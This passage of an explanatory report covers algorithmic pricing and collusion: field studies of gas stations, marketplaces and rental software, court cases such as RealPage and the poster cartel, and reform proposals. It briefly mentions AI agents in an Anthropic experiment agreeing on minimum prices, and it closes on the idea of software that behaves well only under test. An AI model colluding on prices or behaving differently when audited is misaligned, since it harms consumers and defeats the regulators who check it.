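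Most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017, which is also when the software seems to have become available, judging by the suppliers' advertising. In the working paper, stations with a break in the number of price changes went from six changes a day to nine. At stations with a break in response time, the average fell from 64 minutes to 54. These are modest changes for software that can react within seconds, and some of the stations counted as adopters may just have had a new manager or routine.

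A station might also look like an adopter because it is reacting to a competitor that has adopted. Assad and colleagues argue that this was uncommon, since about 390 of the nearly 1,300 markets with two stations had only one adopter by the end of 2018. Conversely, stations that bought the software before 2016 would show no break and count as non-adopters. The researchers expect such errors to make the estimated effects too small, which is reasonable if the errors are unrelated to margins.

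#### The instrument

A station that adopts the software may have a better manager than one that does not, or it may be responding to a change in local demand, and either could affect its margin. The researchers therefore used an instrument, a variable that changes the likelihood of adoption but should not affect margins in any other way. Their instrument is the share of the brand's other stations that have already adopted. A brand can offer training, technical support and subsidies to all its stations, and it is unlikely to base that decision on conditions at any one of them. In the working paper, a share 10 percentage points higher made a station 6.5 percentage points more likely to adopt. The researchers estimated the effect on margins using only the variation in adoption that the instrument predicts.

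The result depends heavily on this step, because comparing adopters with non-adopters directly, with the usual controls, showed a negligible effect on margins. If a brand's headquarters changed something else at the same time, such as taking over pricing decisions from station managers, the estimate would include the effect of that change. The researchers also used the quality of local broadband as the instrument, because most of the software runs online, and found similar and somewhat larger effects. This makes the problem less likely, since a change in a brand's pricing policy would not obviously follow local internet speeds. When they used the adoption share of an unrelated brand, they found no effect, as expected.

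#### One station, two stations

The software could raise margins without weakening competition, by predicting demand better or following wholesale prices more closely. A station without competitors would benefit from that too, so the researchers compared stations that were alone in their postal code with those that had competitors, and then looked at pairs of stations. The table gives the working paper's estimates as changes from an average margin of about 8.3 cents per liter, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the paper's standard errors.

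| Situation | Change in margin (cents per liter) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Station with no competitor adopts | 0.3 | −0.7 to 1.3 |
| Station with competitors adopts | 0.9 | 0.5 to 1.3 |
| One of two stations adopts | −0.8 | −2.4 to 0.8 |
| Both of two stations adopt | 3.2 | 0.8 to 5.6 |

The first two rows are weaker evidence than they appear, because the estimate for stations without competitors is so imprecise that their margins could also have risen by 0.9 cents. According to Clark and Ershov, the final version found a much stronger effect at stations with competitors.

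Markets with two stations provide better evidence. The estimates show little change in margins until both stations adopt the software, which suggests that the benefit comes from how the two programs respond to each other. If the software only helped a station understand its customers, a single adopter should already earn more. When only one station adopted, its competitor's margin also did not change measurably. This counts against the mechanism in Brown and MacKay's *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, in which a difference in pricing speed is enough to raise both sellers' prices.

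Still, the evidence for the largest effect in the study comes from few markets, all of them small. In the working paper, one station adopted after the other in about 70 pairs, and both adopted in the same month in about 30. The researchers worried that some of the 30 were classification errors, but the results held when they excluded those pairs and used only the other 70 or so.

#### A year before margins rose

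In the working paper, the average margin was 0.6 cents higher in the first six months after both stations had adopted, 1.2 cents higher in the next six months and 3.9 cents higher after that. Only the last increase was statistically significant at the 95% level. Assad and colleagues conclude that margins began to rise only about a year after the second station adopted. They take this delay as a sign of learning, arguing that software that merely fails to compete should keep margins high from the start, whereas learning to collude takes time.

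This argument relies too much on the delay. The three estimates fit a gradual rise from the first months about as well as a sudden one after a year, because the last estimate could be anywhere from 0.4 to 7.4 cents. A failure to compete can also develop slowly, as it did for some of the sellers in Baek and colleagues' model who left the rival out of their demand estimates. Station owners may have given the software more freedom as they came to trust it.

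The pace does not match the simulations closely either. Assad and colleagues compare the delay with the time Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning programs take to learn by assuming that a simulated round lasts a few minutes. But a station that changes its price nine times a day makes only about 3,300 changes a year, far too few for those programs unless they had trained offline. The fastest method in Frick's experiments needed far fewer rounds, but it did not learn to punish undercutting.

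#### Faster answers to price cuts

The researchers also looked for changes in behavior that could explain the higher margins. When both stations in a market had adopted pricing software, the probability that one matched the other's price cut within five minutes rose by 18 percentage points. They found no comparable rise in responses to price increases. In pairs without software, the station that was usually more expensive was the cheaper one on about 10% of days. After both adopted, this undercutting practically disappeared, although the estimate is imprecise.

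Part of the first result follows from the study's definition of adoption, which treats a faster response to competitors as one of the signs. The difference between cuts and increases does not follow from the definition, but it makes economic sense. A station gains few customers by cutting its price if a competitor matches every cut within minutes. The effect resembles that of a reward-punishment scheme, and Assad and colleagues suggest that the programs learned from each other's responses that undercutting is unprofitable.

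But a programmer can write "match any price cut immediately" in one line. Two stations using that rule would discourage undercutting from the first day, even if their software learned nothing. The faster responses appeared within the first six months, before margins had measurably risen. The software may have been set to respond quickly from the start, and the owners may have taken longer to discover that they could charge more.

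#### Which software the stations used

The study also cannot establish which pricing software the stations used. A German trade magazine reported in December 2017 that stations could buy software from a2i Systems, a Danish company. According to the working paper, the company's published method trains a neural network to predict outcomes from prices, sales, traffic and similar data. The description does not mention trying out prices to learn, and the researchers think the method looks closer to passive learning than to Q-learning. Harrington (2024) writes that a2i's software was widely adopted in Germany, but the company told Assad and colleagues that it had never been active there.

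If two neighboring stations used the same supplier, its software might have had data from both, or even set both prices with the same goal. Assad and colleagues mention a related case in online advertising, where Decarolis and Rovigatti found that advertisers who used a common bidding intermediary paid the platform less. Assad and colleagues cannot tell whether the German stations had the same supplier, and they recommend that authorities conduct a census. They also say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behavior by any company in the study.

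### Repricers on online marketplaces

Repricers are easier to detect than the stations' software because their prices follow other sellers' prices. *An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace* (Chen, Mislove and Wilson, 2016) classified a seller as algorithmic if its price moved closely with a target, such as the lowest price for the same product. It found more than 500 such sellers in four months of data on 1,641 best-selling products. The method misses software that uses information other than a competitor's price, and best-sellers probably attract more repricers than ordinary products do. The count shows that automated pricing was already common in popular categories, but not how common it was on Amazon overall or whether customers paid more.

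#### Price wars and nightly resets

In *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, Musolff found that when sellers started using a repricer, they lowered their own prices by 16.93% on average, and market prices fell by 9.67%. These figures compare prices before and after a seller switched, so they could also reflect other changes, such as a decision to sell off stock. But a fall in prices is plausible, since most repricers are designed to undercut competitors.

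Suppliers of repricers have a problem if their customers undercut each other down to the minimum price, so they offer a "resetting" strategy. It regularly raises the price, typically at night, in the hope that competitors will follow. Musolff finds that the strategy works. In a simple example, it can raise the average price a great deal, even though the two programs undercut each other all day.

Suppose sellers A and B both have a minimum price of $10, and each uses a program that reprices every 15 minutes to one cent below the other's price. Starting from $20, the price falls by about two cents every 15 minutes, reaches $10 after a little over five days and stays there. A's owner then adds a rule that raises A's price to $20 every night. B's program does not have this rule, but it still aims for one cent below A, so it raises its price to $19.99. The undercutting resumes, but by the following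 night the price has fallen only to about $18.08, and A's rule raises it to $20 again. Buyers pay about $19 on average instead of $10.

A loses few sales during the reset because few people shop at night. B's own undercutting rule makes it follow, so B never has to decide whether to cooperate. The result resembles the price cycles in Klein's simulations, but a person wrote both rules and neither program learned anything. Like the textbook spiral, the scheme is vulnerable to a third seller. If one charged a fixed $12, B would go to $11.99 after the reset and leave A alone at $20.

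Musolff also modeled what would happen as more sellers replaced manual pricing with such rules. In the model, prices fall at first but eventually rise dramatically, and when some repricers compete with each other, the average price reaches the monopoly level. The measured fall of 9.67% may therefore describe only an early phase, although the later rise is only a prediction from the model.

#### Higher and lower prices on bol.com

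Wieting and Sapi, in *Algorithms in the Marketplace*, studied bol.com, the largest online marketplace in the Netherlands and Belgium. They examined the Buy Box price using more than two months of price data for about 2,800 popular products. Algorithmic sellers could either raise or lower that price, and they benefited from each other's presence. Wieting and Sapi consider this mutual benefit consistent with collusion.

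Such data can show little more than that an explanation is consistent with the prices. Sellers do not choose their products at random, so two sellers with good software may both have chosen products that are profitable for other reasons. The benefit could also come from fixed rules, such as price matching or resets. Wieting and Sapi could observe that certain sellers reacted like software, but they could not tell from prices alone whether the software had learned that reaction.

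### Apartment rents

An important difference between pricing software for apartments and marketplace repricers is that competing landlords often use the same supplier. In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) studied the two programs that dominated the American market, YieldStar and Lease Rent Options (LRO). RealPage, which now faces several lawsuits over its software, owned YieldStar and bought LRO in December 2017. Unlike the researchers in Germany, Calder-Wang and Kim could identify the users. They collected management companies' adoption decisions by hand from archived industry surveys, press releases and social media profiles, and combined them with rents and occupancy for buildings in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. By 2019, about a quarter of the buildings in their data used such software.

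Pricing software can change rents in two ways. It may help a landlord respond faster to market conditions, or it may recommend the rents that maximize the joint profit of all its users. The two affect rent and occupancy differently. The first two rows of the table compare users with non-users in the same market, and the third compares users in different neighborhoods.

| Situation | Faster response | Coordination |
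|---|---|---|
| Recession | Lower rent, higher occupancy | Higher rent, lower occupancy |
| Boom | Higher rent, lower occupancy | Higher rent, lower occupancy |
| More nearby buildings use the software | Rent and occupancy move in the same direction | Higher rent, lower occupancy |

During the recession of 2008–2010, users of the software charged lower rents than comparable non-users and filled more apartments. Coordination cannot explain this, so the software evidently made rents more responsive to market conditions. During the recovery of 2014–2016, users charged more and had more vacancies. Both coordination and responsive pricing predict that, so in a study that covered only the boom years, one could easily have been mistaken for the other.

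The third row separates them better. Where more of the nearby buildings used the same software, its users charged higher rents and had lower occupancy. The share of buildings that used the other program had no significant effect. Calder-Wang and Kim call this suggestive but not conclusive. Rising costs in the neighborhoods where the software was spreading would also have raised rents and lowered occupancy.

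#### Inferring conduct from costs

One study estimated how renters choose among apartments in ten cities and tested which of two assumptions about competition better fits the rents. The test works because the same rent implies different costs under each assumption.

An example shows how, using elasticities from an earlier version of the study that appear in the Council of Economic Advisers' *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024). If a typical building alone raises its rent by 1%, it loses about 4.8% of its renters. If all buildings raise rents by 1%, they lose only about 1.9%, because renters have fewer alternatives. Under the standard formula, the markup is the rent divided by this elasticity. If an apartment rents for $1,500 and its owner maximizes only that building's profit, the markup would be about $310, so the cost must be about $1,190. If all owners maximized joint profit, the markup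 would be about $780 and the cost about $720. Users of the software would be somewhere in between, since many buildings do not use it.

Researchers cannot observe these costs directly, but they can check which assumption about landlords' behavior is more plausible. They use factors that affect how much a landlord can charge but not what the apartment costs to run, commonly the features of competing buildings. The implied costs should be unrelated to these factors if the assumption is right. A wrong assumption leaves part of the markup in the cost estimate, so the estimate will be correlated with the factors.

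Before the 2017 acquisition, the test favored joint profit maximization among users of the same software over individual profit maximization, for both YieldStar and LRO. It found no significant evidence of coordination between YieldStar users and LRO users. After the acquisition, the test for coordination across the combined company was also insignificant, which fits RealPage's statement that it kept the two systems separate. This pattern is hard to explain by a general tendency of pricing software to raise rents, because such a tendency would also appear across users of the two products.

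Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that coordination added $25 a month to the average markup in 2019 and that the software covered about 4.2 million apartments. They put the total at about $1.5 billion a year, though $25 a month for 4.2 million apartments comes to $1.26 billion.

The test only shows which of two models fits the data better, and both may be wrong. Calder-Wang and Kim had no access to the programs, so, as they acknowledge, the test also cannot show how the coordination came about. By "coordination" they mean rents that fit joint profit maximization, not an agreement or any particular act. Software that pools its clients' data and recommends rents to all of them can produce such rents by design, without any program learning to collude with another.

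#### Why the estimates differ

The White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) put the cost of coordination much higher, at an average of $70 a month for each apartment that uses the software. This is not independent evidence, because the Council of Economic Advisers took the two sensitivities above from Calder-Wang and Kim. The Council also assumed, without testing, that landlords coordinated, and estimated their sensitivity by interpolating linearly between the two values according to how many apartments used the software.

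With a quarter of apartments on the software, the line gives a sensitivity of about 4.1. Under the standard markup formula, rents are then about 5% higher than without coordination, or roughly $70 on a rent of $1,500. The council notes that it assumes sensitivity stays the same as rents rise. Renters usually become more sensitive as rents go up, so this simplification probably makes the estimate too high. The straight line is also an assumption made for convenience, whereas the lower estimate comes from a full model of which buildings compete for the same renters.

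Even $25 might seem a small effect for coordination among so many landlords. An article published by PYMNTS, which draws on work by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol, suggests that fixed capacity could keep the effect small. If a building with 200 apartments has 10 vacancies, and a neighboring building raises its rents so much that 20 tenants want to move, the first building can take only half of them. When most buildings are nearly full, each landlord already faces limited competition, so coordinating with the others adds little. If this is right, a small effect on rents is weak evidence against coordination, and the same software could have a larger effect in a market with more vacancies.

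### Sharing information without colluding

Sellers who use the same supplier may also change their prices because they know more. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, develop a model to separate this possibility from collusion in RealPage's case. They note that shared information can change prices even when every landlord pursues only its own profit. For example, a landlord with data only on its own building may lower the rent after a few slow weeks. If the software's data show that buildings across the city are filling up, it will recommend waiting. The landlord then charges more without any coordination, because it had underestimated demand. At other times, shared information would lower the rent.

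Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, found that competition weakened and margins rose in a retail gasoline market after one company lost access to detailed, frequently updated competitor prices, while its competitors kept theirs. The change followed the settlement of an antitrust case. The researchers explain the result as a form of commitment. A company that cannot see an undercut cannot respond to it quickly, and its competitors know that its price will stay where it is for a while. That makes it easier for the company to lead prices upward.

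The case complicates the findings from Germany, although it does not isolate the effect of pricing software. In Germany, the ability to match a cut within minutes seemed to support high prices, while in this case the loss of information seemed to support them. Fast data can help sellers discourage undercutting, but can also help sellers compete. The effect depends on who has the data and how their pricing rules use them, so higher prices after a change in information do not by themselves show collusion.

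### Higher prices, interaction and learning

The field studies differ in what they can show. The easiest thing to show is that prices rose after sellers adopted pricing software. Attributing the increase to interaction between programs requires a comparison in which only the number or identity of the programs changes. To show that the programs learned to collude, researchers also need to know how the programs choose prices.

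| Study | Effect on prices or margins | Evidence of interaction | Other explanations for high prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assad and colleagues, gas stations | Higher margins where all stations adopt | Fairly strong, from markets with one and two adopters | Fixed matching rules, a shared supplier, changes in brand policy |
| Musolff, online marketplace | Lower prices after adoption, but resets raise competitors' prices | Strong for resets | Fixed rules, which the study itself identifies |
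| Wieting and Sapi, bol.com | Both higher and lower | Suggestive | Fixed rules, differences between products |
| Calder-Wang and Kim, apartments | Lower rents in recession, higher in recovery, with a markup from coordination | Fairly strong within the same software | Shared software and data, errors in the demand model |

None of these studies documents independent learning algorithms developing tacit collusion in a real market. The German study comes closest, because high margins appeared only after all competitors had adopted pricing software and seem to have taken time to develop. But it does not establish that the stations used learning software, or that competing stations used separate systems. In the resets Musolff documented, programs raised each other's prices, but people designed the rules for that purpose. In the apartment study, the evidence of coordination is strongest among landlords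 whose programs are not independent of one another.

Customers may still have paid too much in each of these markets, whatever the cause. The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that learned collusion does not happen, since most researchers could not have recognized it in their data. A software supplier's records would help far more than another set of prices, because they would show which sellers used which version of a program, what data it received and whether its responses to competitors changed with experience. If a few sellers also agreed to cut prices at random times, researchers could observe the responses directly, as they do in simulations.

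## What court and regulator records show

Competition authorities can obtain evidence that economists usually lack, such as sellers' emails, their software settings and statements from the people who chose those settings. Their files are not a representative sample of how firms use pricing software, because most cases start with a complaint or a confession. Facts that a company has conceded by admitting an infringement are also more reliable than the allegations in a complaint, which one side only hopes to prove. The cases below about shared software and about Amazon rest mostly on complaints.

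### Poster sellers who agreed on prices

The most detailed account is *Case 50223* (2016), a decision by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) about two companies that sold posters and frames on Amazon's British site. GB eye produced posters and supplied them to Trod, an online retailer, but also competed with Trod for customers. By June 2010 Trod was complaining that GB eye undercut it. GB eye did not want to lose its largest independent web customer, so in March 2011 it competed less hard on price, and its Monday orders fell from 416 to 231 within a week. The two companies then looked for a less costly arrangement and agreed not to undercut each other on any product unless a third seller was cheaper.

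At first, neither company trusted the other. On March 24, Trod's repricer was still undercutting GB eye, which had raised its prices. GB eye lowered its prices on about five products to match Trod's, to see whether Trod had switched off its software, and the software undercut it again. "This is the only way to check!" a GB eye employee wrote to Trod. The test was a crude version of the forced price cut that researchers use on simulated sellers.

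The cause was that Trod's repricing program had not saved GB eye to its "ignore list" when Trod tried to add it. The program repriced every 15 minutes according to rules such as undercutting competitors by a certain percentage, and those rules did not apply to sellers on the list.

GB eye soon found that following Trod's prices by hand was too much work and bought its own repricing software. The program undercut other sellers by 25 pence, but under "rule 55" it matched Trod whenever Trod was the cheapest. If Trod charged £3.99 and nobody charged less, GB eye charged £3.99 too, but if a third seller charged £3.75, GB eye could charge £3.50 without breaking the agreement. On the day the program went live, GB eye reported internally that its prices equaled Trod's on 99% of listings.

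These settings removed the competition between the two programs. Two repricers that undercut each other by 25 pence would have taken six moves to bring a £3.99 poster down to £2.59, the lowest price GB eye allowed for its large posters in March 2011. Because Trod ignored GB eye and GB eye matched Trod, only a third seller could start the price falling. In February 2012, Trod's software supplier restored a missing entry on the ignore list, checked the first product in the file, and found that it had gone to Trod's maximum price.

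The arrangement needed maintenance. In August 2012, Amazon changed its interface so that GB eye's program could no longer identify sellers, and the program began undercutting Trod along with everyone else. A month later, Trod complained that prices were collapsing and took GB eye off its ignore list until GB eye repaired its software. GB eye eventually set its program to match the lowest price, whoever charged it, accepting that it would lose sales to other sellers in the meantime. Some of the suspected cheating may have been due to a difference in speed. GB eye thought that it briefly appeared to undercut Trod because its repricer responded to other sellers faster than Trod's did.

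Trod also threatened GB eye with the kind of punishment that researchers have looked for in learning algorithms. In April 2011 it told GB eye it would take the company off the list and "sell all of your posters at a loss." People decided on both the reward and the punishment, and the software carried them out.

The arrangement lasted more than four years, with long gaps in the emails. A GB eye employee explained that the two companies wrote to each other when something went wrong, so the gaps probably mean the software was working. Reliable software would have left the CMA with much less evidence. The investigation began only because GB eye reported the cartel in July 2015, in exchange for immunity. Trod admitted the infringement, and the CMA fined it £163,371. The CMA also considered investigating GB eye's software supplier, which had helped with the settings, but decided this was not a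 priority.

The U.S. Department of Justice brought a similar case in the same trade. According to the charge in *United States of America v. David Topkins* (2015), Topkins, a director at a poster seller, and his co-conspirators discussed prices with other sellers from September 2013 to January 2014. They agreed to adopt specific pricing algorithms to coordinate their price changes, and Topkins wrote the code that set his company's prices accordingly. The sellers also exchanged sales data to check that the algorithms worked. According to the department's *Former E-Commerce Executive Charged with Price Fixing*, Topkins agreed to plead guilty and pay a $20,000 fine in the Antitrust Division's first prosecution involving an online marketplace.

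In both cases the legal question was easy because the sellers had an ordinary price-fixing agreement. They used software because nobody could follow thousands of listings by hand.

### RealPage and its landlords

Competitors who use the same software supplier may never need to contact each other. The U.S. Department of Justice sued RealPage, the rental software supplier discussed in the previous section, in August 2024 and added six large landlords to the suit in January 2025. The department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) alleges that landlords gave RealPage confidential data on applications, signed leases, renewals and occupancy. Two of RealPage's programs allegedly used those data to recommend rents to competing landlords, and the company allegedly designed the software to align its clients' prices. The statement also gives the terms of the department's settlement with RealPage.

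One alleged design feature shows how software can push rents up without anyone choosing a higher rent. The programs used a price range based on competitors' rents, and could recommend rents above that range but not below it. If the range is $1,400 to $1,600, and the model calculates $1,300 in a slow week and $1,700 in a busy one, the calculations average $1,500. The recommendations average $1,550, because the program raises the lower figure to $1,400. If competing buildings' programs then base their own ranges on these rents, those ranges move up too. How much this would add to actual rents depends on how often the model reaches the limits of the range.

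The settlement addresses the main allegations one by one.

| Alleged practice | Settlement term |
|---|---|
| The software uses competitors' confidential data to recommend rents | It may use only the owner's own data and public data, with narrow exceptions |
| RealPage trains its models on competitors' recent data | Confidential training data must be at least 12 months old and not from active leases |
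| Recommendations can exceed the price ceiling but not fall below the floor | Both limits must give way by the same percentage, which the landlord chooses |
| Software features steer landlords toward the recommended rents | Landlords set their own rules for automatic acceptance, and RealPage may not reward or require acceptance |
| Landlords discuss pricing strategies at RealPage's meetings | RealPage may not hold or facilitate such discussions |

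Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, reports that a federal judge approved the Justice Department's settlement with RealPage in May. The terms last seven years, although the department can end them after four. A monitor will check compliance for three years, and the department may inspect the code of RealPage's software.

RealPage did not admit wrongdoing and pays no damages under this settlement, according to Newsday. Its lawyer told ProPublica that the company's use of data had led to lower rents and fewer vacancies. ProPublica also mentions an allegation that one landlord began raising rents within a week of adopting the software and had raised them by more than 25% within 11 months. That allegation only compares a single landlord's rents before and after adoption, and showing what the software contributed would require a comparison with similar buildings.

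Renters sued separately in a class action, and a federal court in Tennessee approved the settlements in October, according to Strupp (2026), *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. State claims are also separate. When a judge approved the Justice Department's settlement, North Carolina's attorney general confirmed to a local station that the state's case was still active, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*.

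Critics of the federal settlement doubt that limits on data are enough. In *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026), the American Antitrust Institute asked how the terms would stop RealPage from recommending above-market rents, especially since the Justice Department had alleged that recommendations raise market prices even when landlords reject them. Lee Hepner of the American Economic Liberties Project told Common Dreams that fixing prices with public data is still price fixing. The government replied that the settlement fully resolves the issues, according to Perlman's *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* (2026).

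The critics have a point, because the settlement still allows one company to recommend rents to competing landlords, and public listings contain a lot of information about competitors' rents. Whether the terms will lower rents depends on what caused the coordination, which the economic study of this software could not determine.

### The same hotel software in two courts

Hotel guests in Las Vegas and Atlantic City sued casino-hotels that used the same revenue management software, and two federal appeals courts reached opposite results. Both courts decided only whether the guests' allegations, if true, would amount to a violation, not what the hotels had done.

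The Las Vegas plaintiffs first alleged a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, in which the supplier is the hub, its separate contracts with competitors are the spokes, and an understanding among the competitors is the rim. A district judge dismissed the claim, and according to Mondaq's *Algorithmic Pricing*, the plaintiffs abandoned it on appeal. They continued to argue that the hotels' separate software licenses together raised room prices.

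The Ninth Circuit rejected this in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (Bea, 2025). The court held that competitors do not break the law merely by independently buying the same supplier's software, even if prices then rise. According to MLex's *Las Vegas hotels, Cendyn get dismissal of US price-fixing claims affirmed* (2025), the court ruled that the law requires a causal link between an agreement and a restraint on competition, and that neither the terms of the licenses nor their operation restrained the hotels. In March 2026, the plaintiffs asked the Supreme Court to review the decision. *From The Strip To SCOTUS* (Brenner, 2026) explains their argument that default settings, automation and incentives can determine prices even when recommendations are formally optional.

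In July 2026 the Third Circuit allowed the Atlantic City case, *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment*, to proceed. The plaintiffs alleged that the software processed each hotel's confidential prices and occupancy together with its competitors', and that every hotel knew this. According to Mondaq's *Room Rate Roulette*, the Las Vegas plaintiffs had not sufficiently alleged that the software used one hotel's confidential data in another's recommendations, and the Ninth Circuit said that such an allegation might have changed its analysis.

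The Third Circuit also relied on allegations that the hotels accepted about 90% of the software's recommendations, needed a special override to depart from them, and received scores for how often they did so. From 2017 to 2019, the hotels' combined occupancy allegedly fell by 8% while room rates rose. The acceptance rate alone is weak evidence, because a hotel would also accept most recommendations from a program that priced rooms well. Falling occupancy with rising rates is more suspicious, although higher costs could produce the same pattern.

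Mondaq's *Leaving Las Vegas* argues that the courts applied the same legal standard to different allegations. If so, whether a claim survives may depend mainly on whether the software combines competitors' confidential data. Under that test, the simulated sellers in this report would be in a strong legal position, because each Q-learning program uses only its own profits and public prices, and an owner who installs one independently has made no agreement with a competitor.

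### Amazon's Project Nessie

A single company can also use software to take advantage of other companies' software. In a 2023 complaint, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that Amazon did this with a program called Project Nessie. According to the complaint, the program predicted which products' prices other online stores would raise if Amazon raised its own. Amazon then allegedly raised those prices and kept them high after the other stores followed. The FTC alleges that this brought Amazon more than $1 billion, and that Amazon paused the program during Prime Day and the holiday season, when more people were watching its prices.

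Amazon responded that the FTC had grossly mischaracterized Nessie. The company said the tool was meant to stop price matching from pushing prices unsustainably low. According to Amazon, Nessie ran for a few years on some products, did not work as intended, and was scrapped.

The alleged strategy makes economic sense against sellers who match prices automatically. In the small market from the section on mathematical results, each seller has no costs and sells 1 − own price + 0.5 × rival's price. If the rival's software copies the first seller's price, the first seller sells 1 − 0.5 × price, and its most profitable price is 1, the monopoly price. Each seller then earns 0.5, instead of 0.444 under competition. The copying software was probably meant to keep its owner competitive, but it removes the other seller's main reason not to raise its price.

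In both accounts, the program factored in other stores' reactions. The accounts differ on whether it raised prices above the competitive level or corrected prices that were too low. A price that a seller calls unsustainable may just be a competitive one. Internal records of what the program maximized would be better evidence than the prices.

The FTC is challenging Amazon's use of Nessie under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair methods of competition" and does not always require an agreement. The FTC does not claim that Amazon agreed with anyone about Nessie. A federal judge allowed the claim to proceed in 2024 and scheduled the trial for February 2027. A win for the FTC would give authorities a way to challenge software that exploits competitors' predictable responses. It would be less useful against two programs that learned to keep prices high together, since neither seller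 would have planned to lead the other.

### Why learned collusion falls outside the usual rules

Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies to a "contract, combination … or conspiracy." European Union law prohibits agreements between companies and "concerted practices," in which companies don't reach a full agreement but knowingly replace the risks of competition with cooperation. British law has a similar prohibition, which the CMA applied to Trod and GB eye. All three laws require some form of contact or common understanding between competitors.

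A high price that several sellers charge independently does not meet that requirement. The Supreme Court wrote in *Brooke Group* (1993) that tacit collusion is "not in itself unlawful." The European Court of Justice held in *Woodpulp* that same year that parallel prices prove a concerted practice only if nothing else plausibly explains them. European law allows companies to adapt intelligently to what their competitors do, because competition would be impossible otherwise.

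The European concept is somewhat broader, as the *Eturas* case (2016) shows. The operator of a Lithuanian travel booking system sent travel agencies a message saying it would limit online discounts to 3%, then changed the software to do so. The Court of Justice held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part in a concerted practice unless they distanced themselves from it, for example by objecting publicly. The agencies did not need to have spoken to each other, but they did need to have known of the message.

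Two independently trained Q-learning programs provide no comparable evidence of an agreement. Suppose they settle at a price of 1.78 in the standard test market, where the competitive price is 1.473. Their owners have exchanged no messages, and both may be unaware that the price is too high. The only signals between the programs are their prices, which sellers have to show customers anyway. Researchers still dispute whether such programs learn to punish undercutting, and even proof that these had would not obviously show that their owners had an agreement.

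Procedural rules make such a case even harder. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), an American plaintiff who alleges an agreement must present facts that make it plausible before the defendants have to hand over internal documents, and parallel prices alone are not enough. The evidence about a pricing program is in its code and training records, which outsiders usually cannot see until a judge lets the case proceed. The Third Circuit eased this problem by not requiring the Atlantic City plaintiffs to explain how the software worked, but they could at least point to a common supplier.

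Existing rules apply more easily to programs that can exchange messages. In guidelines published in 2023, the European Commission compares a pricing algorithm to an employee or consultant working under a company's direction or control, and holds the company responsible for what the algorithm does. On that view, the agents in Anthropic's experiment that agreed on minimum prices would probably make their owners liable in Europe. The later agents had no private channel and matched each other's public prices, which is much closer to lawful parallel pricing.

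### New laws in California and New York

California's AB 325, which took effect on January 1, 2026, defines a common pricing algorithm as any method that two or more people use and that relies on competitor data to influence prices. The law prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy, and coercing someone to adopt the prices it recommends. Plaintiffs can also bring claims more easily under California's antitrust law, because their complaints no longer have to include facts suggesting that the sellers did not act independently.

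That change could help plaintiffs in cases like the one in Las Vegas. But using a common algorithm remains legal in California if there is no conspiracy or coercion. Two sellers whose separately developed programs learned to avoid price cuts would not violate either prohibition.

New York went further, but only for residential rentals. In October 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law, effective that December, that targets software performing a "coordinating function" for landlords. Such software collects rents, occupancy or lease terms from several owners, analyzes them, and recommends rents or other terms. Both the supplier and landlords who set rents based on the recommendations can be liable. The law also covers software that uses nonconfidential data, which addresses Hepner's objection to the federal settlement.

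RealPage challenged the state law in federal court in November 2025. The company argues that the First Amendment protects its recommendations as speech, and that the state cannot prohibit advice based on public information. The dispute shows how hard it is to regulate data rather than agreements. A rule limited to confidential data may not prevent coordination through public prices, while a broader rule also covers advice that a landlord could lawfully get from a person who reads the listings.

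### Proposals for reform

Maureen Ohlhausen (2017), then acting chair of the FTC, defended the existing rules in a speech called *Should We Fear the Things That Go Beep in the Night?* She suggested replacing the word "algorithm" with "a guy named Bob." If competitors may not give Bob their pricing strategies and let him tell them all what to charge, they may not use software for this either. This test works well for Topkins and for the allegations against RealPage, but it does not help when each company has its own algorithm, which does not communicate with the others and has learned from experience that price cuts are unprofitable.

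Harrington would prohibit certain pricing algorithms. Courts would examine a program's code for rules that reward high prices and punish low ones, and a seller would be liable for using a prohibited program even without an agreement with competitors. Deciding which programs to prohibit is difficult because prices can stay high without any clear punishment rule in the code.

Alexander MacKay and Samuel Weinstein, in *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022), propose restricting what algorithms can do, for example by limiting how they use competitors' prices. No one would need to identify a punishment to enforce such a rule. The rule would have stopped the textbook spiral and would weaken both price matching and learned retaliation. But sellers also use competitors' prices to compete, and in the gasoline market that Byrne and colleagues studied, margins rose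 after one company lost access to detailed data on its rivals. A general restriction could therefore raise prices in some markets.

Other scholars would base liability on the pricing outcome. Richard Posner argued in 1969 that courts should treat tacit collusion as an agreement and use economic evidence to prove it. Louis Kaplow takes a related position in *Competition Policy and Price Fixing* (2013), pointing out that customers pay the same high price whether or not the sellers talked. A law that depends on communication may also miss the most harmful markets, because sellers who can coordinate easily have the least need to talk.

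In 1962 Donald Turner raised the classic objection that a court cannot sensibly order a seller to ignore how its competitors will respond. Software weakens this objection, since a court can order a company to change its program's objective or inputs and then check the code. Proving a violation remains difficult, because a test based on outcomes needs an estimate of the competitive price, which the parties would dispute in nearly every real market. Some economists would avoid needing that estimate by measuring a seller's regret from its own pricing records. Companies would also need to know in advance what is prohibited. A seller whose profits rose because its software predicted demand well should not have to prove that its competitor's software did not cause the increase.

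## What tests of a single algorithm miss

Several reform proposals involve examining one program at a time. Harrington suggests that authorities could read a program's code, or run it on simulated market data and watch what it charges. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, doubt that such trial runs reveal much. Pricing programs take so many inputs that a tester can try only a tiny share of combinations, and real markets may produce inputs that no regulator thought of. A company could even write software that behaves well only under test, as Volkswagen did with its emissions controls.

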